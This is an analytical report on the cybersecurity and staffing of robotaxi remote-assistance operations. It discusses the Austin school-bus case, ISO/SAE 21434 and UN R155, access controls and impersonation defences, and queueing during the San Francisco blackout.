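At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was facing the other way and picking up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.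 Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered. There was no crash and no sign of an attack.

So the car did not reject unsafe advice, probably because of the kind of advice it was. When an assistant suggests a path, the car can check it against its sensor data, which will show a cyclist or a wall. Here the assistant answered a factual question that the software could not settle confidently from its own perception, so the software had little basis for overruling the answer. The companies' assurance may hold for paths that lead into obstacles but fail for a wrong answer about a traffic signal.

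The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". Possible reasons include a poor picture, a habit of answering quickly, and the sight of other traffic driving past. Markey's office asked whether the assistant held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, but neither a missing licence nor a delay seems the most likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its staff in the Philippines. Waymo says the median one-way delay from its American centres is about 150 milliseconds, and the car was standing still.

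*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, traces earlier incidents with school buses to a release of the car's software in August 2025. Cars that had stopped for a bus would determine that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and move off again. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, eight weeks before the Austin case. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations under review came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It is unclear how many of these violations involved an assistant.

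The NTSB has not published a probable cause for the January case, only a preliminary report dated 3 March 2026. It has since added a 25 March incident to the same investigation, according to Talk1370, an Austin radio station. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

An attacker may gain more by giving the car a false fact than a false path. An intruder using that assistant's account would have needed to type one word. The company could require two assistants to agree before a car passes anything that might be a legal signal to stop. An intruder would then need two accounts and would have to happen to receive the same request on both. This would help less against honest mistakes, because two people looking at the same unclear picture may well misread it in the same way. For a school bus, the car could also wait, though this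 would cause a short delay.

### What a security management system must contain

If an intruder had given the answer in Austin, whoever designed the prompt, whoever decided that one answer was enough, and whoever issued the account might all have had to explain it. Two documents set out how a vehicle company should divide such duties. ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, is an engineering standard for road vehicle cybersecurity. UN Regulation 155 is a legal requirement for manufacturers seeking approval to sell vehicles in the European Union, Japan and other places that apply it.

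Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to have a cybersecurity management system, meaning a set of processes and responsibilities for handling the risk of attack. The system must cover development, production and the vehicle's years on the road. An approval authority inspects it and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must be able to identify and assess threats, test its protections, keep the assessment current, detect attacks, respond within a reasonable time and manage the risks that suppliers bring. The manufacturer must also report to the authority at least once a year.

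ISO/SAE 21434 describes how to do much of this work. Its threat assessment starts with something worth protecting, such as the commands that reach a car's brakes. The analyst describes the damage if an attacker interferes with it and rates the impact on safety, money, operation and privacy. The analyst then rates how feasible each route of attack is. The two ratings together give a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. For remote driving, a stolen account would have a severe impact on safety. Hardware login keys make the theft less feasible, and a 10 mph speed limit reduces its impact.

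Regulation 155 covers people as well as machines. Its list of threats includes staff who abuse their privileges, operators or maintenance engineers who are tricked into enabling an attack, and failures to follow security procedures. The corresponding measures include giving each role the least access it needs and logging how people use it.

Neither document prescribes job titles. ISO/SAE 21434 requires the company to assign responsibilities, tell people about them and give those responsible the authority to carry them out. The right-hand column below therefore shows one reasonable arrangement for a robotaxi company. A small firm would have to combine some of the posts.

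| Duty | Main source | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the security policy, assign responsibilities and provide money and staff | ISO/SAE 21434 | Chief executive |
| Assess threats and keep the assessment current | Both | Head of vehicle security, with experienced operators |
| Agree with each supplier on who does which security work | Both | Head of purchasing, with the head of vehicle security |
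| Limit what each operator's account can do, and log its use | Regulation 155 | Head of remote operations |
| Watch for attacks and new vulnerabilities, and respond | Both | Manager of the security operations centre |
| Report to the approval authority | Regulation 155 | Head of regulatory compliance |
| Audit the management system independently | ISO/SAE 21434 | Someone outside the teams that run it |

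Authority is what a security role is most likely to lack. A head of security who must detect attacks but has to wake three executives for approval before suspending a compromised account has the responsibility without the power to act on it. The company should record who can suspend an account at any hour and who can overrule that decision.

Both documents also fit a robotaxi fleet imperfectly, because they grew out of an industry in which a manufacturer sells a car and someone else drives it. ISO/SAE 21434 covers the vehicle's electronics and their interfaces, but not systems outside the vehicle, such as a control room. Regulation 155 lists attacks through remote servers, but it places the duty on the manufacturer. The car in Austin was a Jaguar with Waymo's driving system and Waymo's assistants, so a certificate covering the Jaguar as it left the factory would give no assurance about the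 desk in Michigan.

The United States does not apply Regulation 155, so American operating companies adopt the cybersecurity management systems it requires voluntarily. Tesla was the only one of the seven companies to mention ISO/SAE 21434 to Senator Markey, in a single sentence claiming that the security framework for its vehicles was certified. Such certification is useful, but it does not show whether the accounts of people who can drive a Tesla remotely have the right limits.

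### Duties in Britain and California

Britain and California have both gone further in making a company answer for a vehicle with nobody in the driver's seat. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for whether the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems during the journey. One company may hold both roles. If different companies hold them, the theft of an operator's account would probably concern both, since one issued the account and the other designed the vehicle that accepted its commands.

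Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if no individual is controlling it, or monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. Advice like Aurora's seems to fit that definition. Having a Tesla operator drive at 10 mph would not, so a British operating company would need another legal basis for letting operators drive as a last resort.

California's rules are more specific about remote staff. They set licensing qualifications, as well as permitting and training requirements, for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the state Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The new rules do not change the separate requirements that the state's Public Utilities Commission sets for robotaxi companies, as the law firm Covington (2026) notes.

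| | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Law since May 2024, but the government's June 2025 timetable puts full implementation in the second half of 2027, with pilots from spring 2026 | Adopted on 28 April 2026; some provisions took effect at once and others follow in phases |
| Who answers for the vehicle | Authorised self-driving entity | Manufacturer, including a company that installs a driving system in another firm's car |
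| Who answers for daily operation | Licensed operator, where nobody on board is in charge | The manufacturer that holds the permit |
| Remote staff | The Act leaves the details to regulations | Licensing, permitting and training requirements |
| Enforcement | Compliance notices, fines, and suspension or withdrawal of authorisation | Notices for traffic violations; limits on fleet size, place, speed and weather; suspension of permits |

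California sets different requirements for remote assistance and remote driving. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the last draft published for comment before adoption, defined a remote driver as someone who performs part or all of the driving task in real time, and counted giving the vehicle new goals as assistance. Waymo's 2 mph tool is close to the line between the two. Its user decides that the car should move and roughly where, while the car's own system carries out the movement. Waymo calls this assistance, but a regulator could reasonably disagree.

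The same draft included remote assistance systems in its definition of cybersecurity. It also required the safety case, a company's structured argument that its vehicles are safe enough, to cover cybersecurity. The safety case would therefore have to address the security of the control room, which ISO/SAE 21434 does not cover.

California also gives local emergency officials some command over a fleet. They may declare an area closed to autonomous vehicles, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. It must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. These rules are sensible for a fire, but they give an impersonator a way to clear a neighbourhood of robotaxis and leave the company little time to check who is calling. The company and the city should agree on a way to verify these orders before the first emergency. Somebody in the control room needs the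 authority to refuse an order that fails the check, and a manager needs to decide in advance that the company will defend that refusal.

### Who takes the blame

The British and Californian rules make companies answer to the state, but inside a company the blame may still fall on whoever handled the system last. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may similarly take the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

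One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signalled a relief valve to close, but the valve had stuck open. Operators thought it had closed, and their response made the accident worse. Much of the early blame fell on them. Nobody had attacked the plant, but an attacker who falsified a display could put operators in the same position.

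Waymo would have learned very little from the Austin violation if it had blamed only the assistant in Michigan who typed the wrong word. Its practice of immediately decertifying assistants who make mistakes would deal with that person, but not with a yes-or-no prompt whose wrong answer sends a car past children, or with the design that let one answer settle the matter. The assistant's mistake also doesn't explain the earlier violations, which Waymo itself attributed to software.

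An attack could make the misplaced blame worse. Aurora links every recorded session to the specialist's user ID, which is good practice, but if a thief uses the account, the thief's actions are recorded under the specialist's ID. Investigators then have to establish that someone else was at the keyboard, and a company embarrassed by its weak logins has a reason not to investigate thoroughly. An operator who expects to be blamed also has a reason not to report clicking on a suspicious link when the security team most needs to know.

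There is still a good case for holding individuals responsible, because some acts are within one person's control, such as selling a password or watching a video instead of the road. In 2018, in another case with no attacker, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB concluded that the safety driver had failed to monitor the road because of a mobile phone, and that Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and inadequate risk assessment had contributed. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Elish's argument applies to how the consequences fell, but the driver's phone use still matters.

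The other reason is that when people share responsibility, it is easy for none of them to take it. If a company can blame every failure on "the system", no manager has to explain why one account could unlock every car in the fleet. The British Act partly addresses this by requiring regulated companies to nominate an individual who is responsible for the safety information they give to the authorities, and who can face criminal liability if it is false or incomplete. This places a personal duty on someone senior enough to have some control over the matter.

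Control also seems the right test of whether an operator is responsible. An operator who took a bribe should answer for it. One who had a blurred picture, eight seconds and a queue of waiting cars probably could not even understand the system, which is the first of Ditz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight. In that case the company should question the manager who set the queue and the engineer who approved the picture, which it can do only if it recorded who made those decisions.

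## Controlling access, insiders and impersonators

Records that link a decision to an operator are useful only if nobody else can use that operator's account. The seven companies that wrote to Senator Markey described controls on hiring, logins, permissions and the control room. None of them reported an attack through an operator's account in their letters, so readers can tell which attacks the controls should block but not how often they have blocked one.

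### From hiring to leaving

Waymo's letter describes criminal background checks, a requirement for at least five years of clean driving, and random drug and alcohol tests of 45% of assistants every three months. May Mobility also searches a national database of sex offenders. Such checks can keep out applicants with a record of violence or fraud, but they are better at finding bad drivers than people an attacker could bribe. None of the letters mentions checking applicants' finances, and someone who passes every check can still take a bribe later. In 2020 a Russian man offered a worker at Tesla's Nevada factory a million dollars to plant malicious software in the company's network. The attack failed because the worker reported the offer.

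Waymo and Tesla both require hardware-based multi-factor authentication, so operators need a physical device as well as something like a password to log in. An attacker who steals a password, for example through a fake website, still lacks the device. Waymo's assistants also work only on company computers that Waymo manages and monitors, and Zoox's robotaxis communicate over a private wireless network that only authorised devices can join. These measures don't stop someone from using a computer where an operator has already logged in.

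Waymo limits each account to the tasks its owner has passed a test for. Assistants cannot access the systems that enforce these limits, so they cannot give themselves new permissions. If a thief steals the account of someone certified only to check whether cabins are clean, the thief cannot use it to suggest a path. Motional's agents can look through the exterior cameras but have no access to cabin cameras or audio, so a corrupt agent could not sell recordings of passengers.

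Software at Waymo and Tesla assigns vehicles to operators, so an operator cannot look up the car carrying a former partner or a politician. The same limit should apply to supervisors and engineers, who may have tools for finding any car in the fleet.

Waymo bans personal electronic devices on its operations floor and admits only people with the right badge, though a stranger could still get in if an employee held the door. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing on its operators' computers. The company describes these measures as a way to prevent distraction, but they also make it harder to photograph a screen or open a malicious web page.

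May Mobility records operators' screens throughout their shifts, and Zoox logs everything its operators enter. Recording makes a bad command hard to deny afterwards, which may deter someone considering a bribe if somebody reviews the recordings, but it does not prevent the first bad command. If a company reviews a random 1% of sessions, an operator who misuses one session has a 99% chance of escaping review, and one who misuses ten has a 90% chance. Auditors would do better to look first at unusual sessions, such as one where an operator unlocked a door that no passenger had asked to open.

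The last control is to remove access promptly when people leave. Waymo can decertify an assistant instantly, so it can presumably cut off a departing worker just as fast, and May Mobility reviews access regularly. But none of the companies says in its letter how soon people who leave lose their accounts. The risk is probably greatest where a contractor helps manage the staff, because the contractor may learn of a departure days before the operating company does. One remedy is to make accounts work only during their owners' scheduled shifts. A departed worker's account would then stop working once they were off the roster, even if nobody closed it, and a stolen account would be useless for most of the day.

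### Two people for a fleet-wide command

These controls limit the harm one account can do to one vehicle at a time. A fleet-wide command, such as a stop or a software update, also needs a two-person rule, under which the command takes effect only after a second authorised person approves it. No such rule appears in the letters, but several companies withheld their internal procedures as confidential and may well have one.

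Requiring two people to approve a fleet-wide command can reduce the risk from forged requests. If each person wrongly approves 5% of an attacker's requests and they judge independently, both will approve 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05), a twentieth of the rate for one person.

In practice the second person may just trust the first. Suppose this happens in 60% of cases, and in the other 40% the second person checks properly and errs 5% of the time, as before. The probability that the forged command gets through is then 0.05 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 3.1%, so the second person removes less than half of the risk left by the first.

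The table extends the example to an attacker who tries 20 times without arousing suspicion, and to a corrupt first approver who always says yes.

| Approval from | One forged request succeeds | At least one of 20 succeeds | Succeeds if the first approver is corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| Two people who judge independently | 0.25% | 5% | 5% |
| Two people, the second following the first in 60% of cases | 3.1% | 47% | 62% |

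The last column matters most for insider risk. A second person who usually follows the first gives little protection if the first is corrupt. If the corrupt person goes second, the honest one has already made a proper check, and the figure falls to 5%. A company can make following harder by hiding the first person's decision from the second and by having software choose the second person from another site. The two should also check the request by different routes, because if both read the same forged e-mail, they may make the same mistake even without seeing each other's answers.

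Requiring two people to approve each command slows every command and blocks some genuine ones. If each person wrongly refuses 2% of genuine commands, the two together will block about 4%. A software update can wait an hour for a second approval, but a stop order may be too urgent to wait even a minute. A company could let one person stop the cars in a single district and require two people to stop the whole fleet.

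### The dispute over Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that the company used remote assistants overseas. The Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) asked the Department of Transportation to investigate, and Senator Edward J. Markey later asked NHTSA to do the same. According to his office, Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants abroad. Markey objects to the connection delay, the assistants' foreign driving licences and the foreign laws that may apply to their work.

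The objection about delay seems the weakest. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from abroad. Markey's office points out that the second figure is two-thirds higher, but the difference is a tenth of a second, and Waymo's assistants in either country take seconds to answer a request. Waymo argues that the network route matters more than geographic distance. Markey's report supports this, since it shows that information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from Motional's vehicles to its operators, all of whom work in Las Vegas. But a median doesn't show the slowest connections. May Mobility's delay is usually 100 to 140 milliseconds but can reach 500, and Waymo's letter gives no worst-case figure.

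Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American driving test, because the rules of the road differ. Waymo requires its overseas assistants to hold a licence that the Philippine authorities recognise and to speak English at an upper-intermediate level. It trains them on local American road rules and retrains them every six months. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin came from Michigan, but one case cannot show which group makes more mistakes. Waymo could largely settle that question by publishing error rates for each centre. A driving licence, foreign or American, is not evidence that its holder would refuse a bribe.

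The objection about foreign law is harder to dismiss. Markey's office says that overseas centres may be subject to foreign laws and standards instead of American cybersecurity and data-protection requirements. Waymo responds mostly by describing its own controls: its accounts open only certified tools, it manages the devices, its own staff supervise alongside the vendors, and only the American Event Response Team handles emergencies. These controls should work as well in the Philippines as in Arizona, but they do not determine which police force would investigate a bribed assistant, or what would happen if a local court ordered a vendor to hand over a computer.

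In a February press release on Capitol Releases, Senator Markey also warned that hostile actors who physically seized an overseas centre might gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles". That overstates the access they would gain at Waymo, whose overseas assistants cannot drive the cars or use the 2 mph tool. Intruders at their desks could still give false answers like the one in Austin. If Waymo's four centres are about the same size, one captured centre might receive a quarter of all requests.

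Waymo says having several centres makes its service harder to attack, because work moves automatically to another site when one has an outage. But a captured centre would keep answering, so it would not look like an outage. Somebody elsewhere would have to notice that the answers were wrong and have the authority to disconnect it. This also applies to a centre in Michigan, although American police could probably reach it sooner than one abroad.

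When Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to the companies in February, only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States, according to his office. In March he announced that he was working on a bill to set national standards for delay and for operators' location and qualifications. A rule about location would simplify legal oversight, but it would not prevent a caller from deceiving an assistant based in the United States.

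### Callers who pretend to be someone else

*Social Engineering in Cybersecurity* (2021) lists common pretexts, including posing as a colleague in trouble, a technical support worker or a maintenance worker who needs to reach someone's desk. A robotaxi company gets calls from many more strangers than an ordinary office does. Some of them have real emergencies, so the company cannot make every caller prove who they are before it acts.

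Calling back is the simplest way to check a caller's identity. The operator ends the call, looks up the number of the caller's claimed organisation in the company's own directory and rings it. The operator must not use a number given by the caller or shown on the telephone's display, because attackers can fake a displayed number. A familiar voice is poor evidence of identity, since software can now imitate one from a short recording.

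To avoid delaying the response to a real emergency, the operator can divide each request into a step that does little harm if the caller is lying and a step that could do serious harm. The operator takes the first step immediately and the second only after the check. The table shows one way to do this.

| Caller claims to be | What an attacker may want | Do immediately | Do after a check |
|---|---|---|---|
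| Police officer | A district cleared of robotaxis, or a car unlocked | Stop sending more cars there | Clear the area or unlock the car |
| Passenger | A car's location, or a new destination | Speak to the cabin through the car's own audio | Reveal the location or change the destination |
| Supplier's engineer | Remote access to vehicles | Write down the request | Open a connection |
| Operator who has lost a login device | A working login | Block the lost device | Issue a new one |

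A call claiming to be from the police is the hardest to handle because California gives a company only two minutes to direct its cars out of an area that officials have closed. One operator can stop new trips into the area while another calls the police dispatch centre on a stored number. If the dispatcher knows nothing about the order, the company should refuse it. If nobody answers within about 90 seconds, it seems better to clear a few blocks anyway, because obstructing a fire engine is worse than losing some fares. The company should never clear a whole city because of one unverified call.

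A passenger is easier to check. Tesla's operators can talk to riders through the car, and a reply from the cabin shows that the speaker is inside. The speaker may not be the customer, so a change of destination should also need confirmation in the customer's app. If someone may be hurt, operators should get help before making these checks. The Star reported 911 calls about robotaxi riders who were only asleep, but an operator cannot be sure that a motionless passenger is only sleeping.

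Suppliers can usually wait, so the company can refuse to open a connection during any incoming call and ring the contact named in the contract instead. A request to replace a lost login device is dangerous because an attacker could use it to get around the hardware login. The operator's manager should confirm the person's identity face to face or by video, and the company should disable the old device straight away. If the caller was an impostor, the real operator loses a few minutes of work.

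Training helps staff to recognise these tricks, but they cannot stay suspicious all day, so *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022) recommends several layers of defence. A written call-back rule is one such layer, and it also gives a junior operator a polite way to put off an angry caller who claims to be a police captain.

### The robot at the dormitory door

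Impersonators also turn up in person. They may carry a parcel and ask an employee to hold the door, or wear a uniform and a printed badge and follow employees back from lunch. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would let in a robot that could not show it had permission to enter.

On several evenings in March 2016, the researchers put a small wheeled robot at the card-controlled doors of two Harvard student residences. A hidden operator drove it and chose what it said. When someone approached, the robot asked to come in, and it succeeded only if that person held the door or pressed the button to open it. In some trials it carried a box of cookies, displayed the name of an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. In others it waited inside and asked to leave. The experiment involved 108 people in 72 trials.

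| Robot's request | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the building | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Enter, with no disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Enter, as a cookie delivery | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

The disguise made a large difference to people who were alone, and statistical tests support that result. Booth and colleagues had also expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in, because only entry threatens security. People did let it out more often, but the difference was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

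Signs at the doors discouraged students from letting others in, and less than a week earlier the students had received an e-mail about thieves who followed residents inside. One group asked the robot whether it had a card, got no proper answer and let it in anyway. In 15 trials someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those trials people still helped it. Some of them mentioned a bomb only afterwards, when an interviewer asked about their concerns, so they may not have been thinking of one at the door.

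The findings from a student residence may not apply to a control room, and the novelty of a talking robot may have affected them. But Booth and colleagues also cite a 1999 test in which undercover agents tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. Those agents were people, and the airport staff had good reason to take security seriously.

Later experiments found mostly similar results. Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, put a humanoid robot by a secured entrance in Ghent, where staff had strict instructions to admit nobody. Of 20 people, eight let it in, eight ignored it, and four challenged it and refused. When the robot came back at lunchtime as a pizza courier, staff admitted it in every one of about a dozen encounters.

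*Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* (Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) reported the opposite result. Students followed a delivery robot through a university library until it stopped at an emergency exit, and nobody opened the door for it. But the robot only beeped, and several students did not understand what it needed them to do, so they may have been more confused than cautious. When the same robot stopped outside a private common room, most people who were alone left an unlabelled package in the corridor, but most went in when the package had a label.

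Whether people comply with a robot also depends on what it asks for. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of robots making requests and asked whether they would comply. Depending on the robot, only 25% to 38% said they would hand over identification, while 66% to 88% said they would unplug another robot's internet cable. The situations were imagined, but the answers suggest that people guard their own documents more carefully than someone else's machine. An attacker might therefore need only a plausible request to get someone to disconnect an autonomous vehicle.

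At Harvard, groups admitted the undisguised robot far more often than people on their own did, and Wolfert and colleagues noticed that larger groups in Ghent were more willing too. Booth and colleagues suggest that people may have felt reassured by the presence of others. Under the two-person rule, two operators who discuss a strange request at the same desk could reassure each other in the same way, which is another reason to have them decide separately.

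A company can install a gate at the control-room entrance that admits one person per badge, so employees have no door to hold open for a courier. It can also send every delivery to a reception desk outside the secure area. It should not rely on employees to turn away someone whose hands are full, because refusing can feel rude.

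## Staffing for ordinary demand and for surges

An attacker who cannot get into the control room may still be able to keep all its staff too busy to help. Whether this works depends on how many requests arrive, how long each one takes and how many staff are free to answer. The operating company largely determines staffing when it draws up the roster, weeks before it knows that day's demand.

### How many vehicles one person can serve

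In human-robot interaction research, fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect tolerance (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without the person's attention. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly how long the person must then spend on the robot, including time to work out what is going on.

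fan-out = (NT + IE) / IE

Suppose a robotaxi drives for 59.5 minutes and then needs 0.5 minutes of help. Its fan-out, the number of such cars one person can serve, is 60 / 0.5 = 120. A robot that needs constant steering has almost no neglect tolerance, so its fan-out is about one.

The number of drones one operator can handle depends on the task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that an experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones, but could manage the missions and payloads of no more than three. Better displays and decision aids improved the operators' performance but did not raise the usual number of drones per operator.

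Olsen and Wood's later experiments supported the fan-out equation, but the equation describes favourable conditions. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that it assumes the operator deals with robots one after another and that there are no false alarms. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the operator has more to remember about each. Waymo's assistants avoid some of that burden because they don't stay with the same cars.

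An attacker would try to break the assumption that robots need help one at a time. If 120 cars send requests at even intervals over an hour, one operator is busy for the whole hour but no car waits. If all 120 requests arrive at once, the last car waits almost an hour. The fan-out is 120 in both cases because it is an average and doesn't reflect when requests arrive.

### The waiting formula

Telephone companies had the same problem when staffing switchboards. The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a caller has to wait when calls arrive at random. *Beyond safety drivers* (Hampshire, Bao and colleagues, 2020) applied it to remote staff for driverless vehicles.

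Let C be the number of people on duty and q the amount of work, measured as the number of people it would keep constantly busy. To find q, multiply the requests per hour by the hours each one takes. Then:

P(wait) = T / (T + 1 + q + q²/2! + … + q^(C−1)/(C−1)!)

where T = (q^C / C!) × C / (C − q)

Requests that have to wait will wait, on average, for the average time it takes to handle one request divided by (C − q). This formula works only while C is larger than q. If there is more work than the staff can handle, the queue keeps growing.

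The example below uses Waymo's figures of about 70 assistants on duty and over 3,000 vehicles. Waymo and the other companies withhold their request rates, so the rates here are invented, as is the figure of 30 seconds per request.

If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the work occupies 3,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 25 people. A company would need more than 25 because requests cluster by chance, and operators can't use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. With 30 people on duty, a quarter of the requests would wait, for an average of six seconds. With 40, fewer than one in 200 would wait, and with 70, practically none would.

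The next table keeps the 70 people and raises the number of requests.

| Requests an hour | People kept busy | Requests that wait | Average wait for those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 25 | Almost none | Under 1 second |
| 7,200 | 60 | 15% | 3 seconds |
| 8,000 | 67 | 59% | 9 seconds |
| 8,300 | 69 | 88% | 36 seconds |

Demand can more than double while hardly affecting the cars, but after that a few hundred extra requests an hour can make the waits several times longer. A manager who watches only the average wait would therefore get little warning of the increase.

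At 9,000 requests an hour, the 70 assistants can answer 8,400. If requests keep arriving at that rate, 600 cars are waiting after an hour, and a new request waits over four minutes (600 / 8,400 of an hour). If demand then falls back to 3,000 an hour, the assistants clear the queue in about seven minutes.

At 15,000 requests an hour, the queue grows by 110 a minute, because 70 people can answer only 8,400 an hour. If requests kept arriving at that rate, 1,650 cars would be waiting after 15 minutes and a new request would take 12 minutes. After an hour, 6,600 requests would be waiting and a new one would take 47 minutes. A fleet of 3,000 cars could not produce a queue of 6,600 if each car sends one request at a time, because stopped cars send no new ones. If every moving car sends five requests an hour, the queue levels off at about 1,320 stopped cars, because the other 1,680 send only as many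 requests as the staff can answer. Each car then waits about nine minutes for its answer, drives for 12 and stops again.

Real requests also cluster more than the formula assumes. Hampshire and colleagues give the example of a fallen tree, where the first car to reach it asks for help and so do the cars close behind. They estimated that, with a tenth of vehicles driverless, the San Francisco area would need 39 staff if requests came at random and 51 if they were strongly clustered. In a more mathematical paper with the same main title, *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) analyse requests that arrive in large batches. In their model, the number of staff has to grow in proportion to the size of the batch, so a fixed safety margin is not enough. Their batches come from splitting one car's question among many people, but they note that disasters can also produce large batches.

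Fleet growth adds to the problem. The 4,488 vehicles in the recall that Rivers reported would keep 37 people busy at one request per vehicle per hour, and 112 at three. Waymo says software improvements have materially reduced requests per mile, which would lower the staff needed for ordinary demand. The staff needed in a surge depends more on how many cars meet the same problem at once.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

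On Saturday 20 December, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the area. By evening, Waymo's cars were blocking junctions, and some were blocking each other, although nobody had attacked the company.

Waymo (2026) later gave the sequence of events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and for the next five hours the cars had no notable trouble with them. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling cars back to the depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for remote assistance rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark signals. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it the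 next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that it may go. A slow answer would matter less on an ordinary day because, according to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers. But at the dark signals, cars that had asked for confirmation waited for it.

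Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days after the blackout, reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. The confirmation requests came in what Waymo called "a concentrated spike", which created a backlog and added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

At first Waymo would not say how many cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told regulators on 9 January that the figures might be trade secrets. Three weeks later the company disclosed that its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, including stops for ordinary traffic jams. In more than 96% of these, the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled,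 but this must be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

People had to retrieve the cars by hand in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also reported that at least three cars hindered the emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. In one case the city waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road.

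Several experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by law professor Bryant Walker Smith, considers that possibility and also suggests that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that the company might have sorted and assigned the requests badly. Assigning requests poorly can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff would alone. Waymo's account of a backlog fits this last explanation best, but the company has not published enough about its queue to show how much of the delay came from sorting and how much from too few people.

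Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, blamed an "operational management failure" at Waymo, which could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having problems.

Waymo's explanation and Koopman's charge can both be true. The spike explains why the queue formed, but Waymo had decided how many people would answer and which requests the cars would send them. It wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Checks that were manageable with a small fleet had become a latent condition in a large one. A power cut was also easy to foresee. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA,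 said that "California loses power all the time."

Koopman's point about timing is harder to judge. If the first five hours really went well, the rule would have required Waymo to stop at about 5 p.m., 55 minutes before it did. That is a long delay in an overload; in the worked example, 55 minutes at 9,000 requests an hour leaves 550 cars waiting. But a company that suspended service at every rise in requests would often do so unnecessarily.

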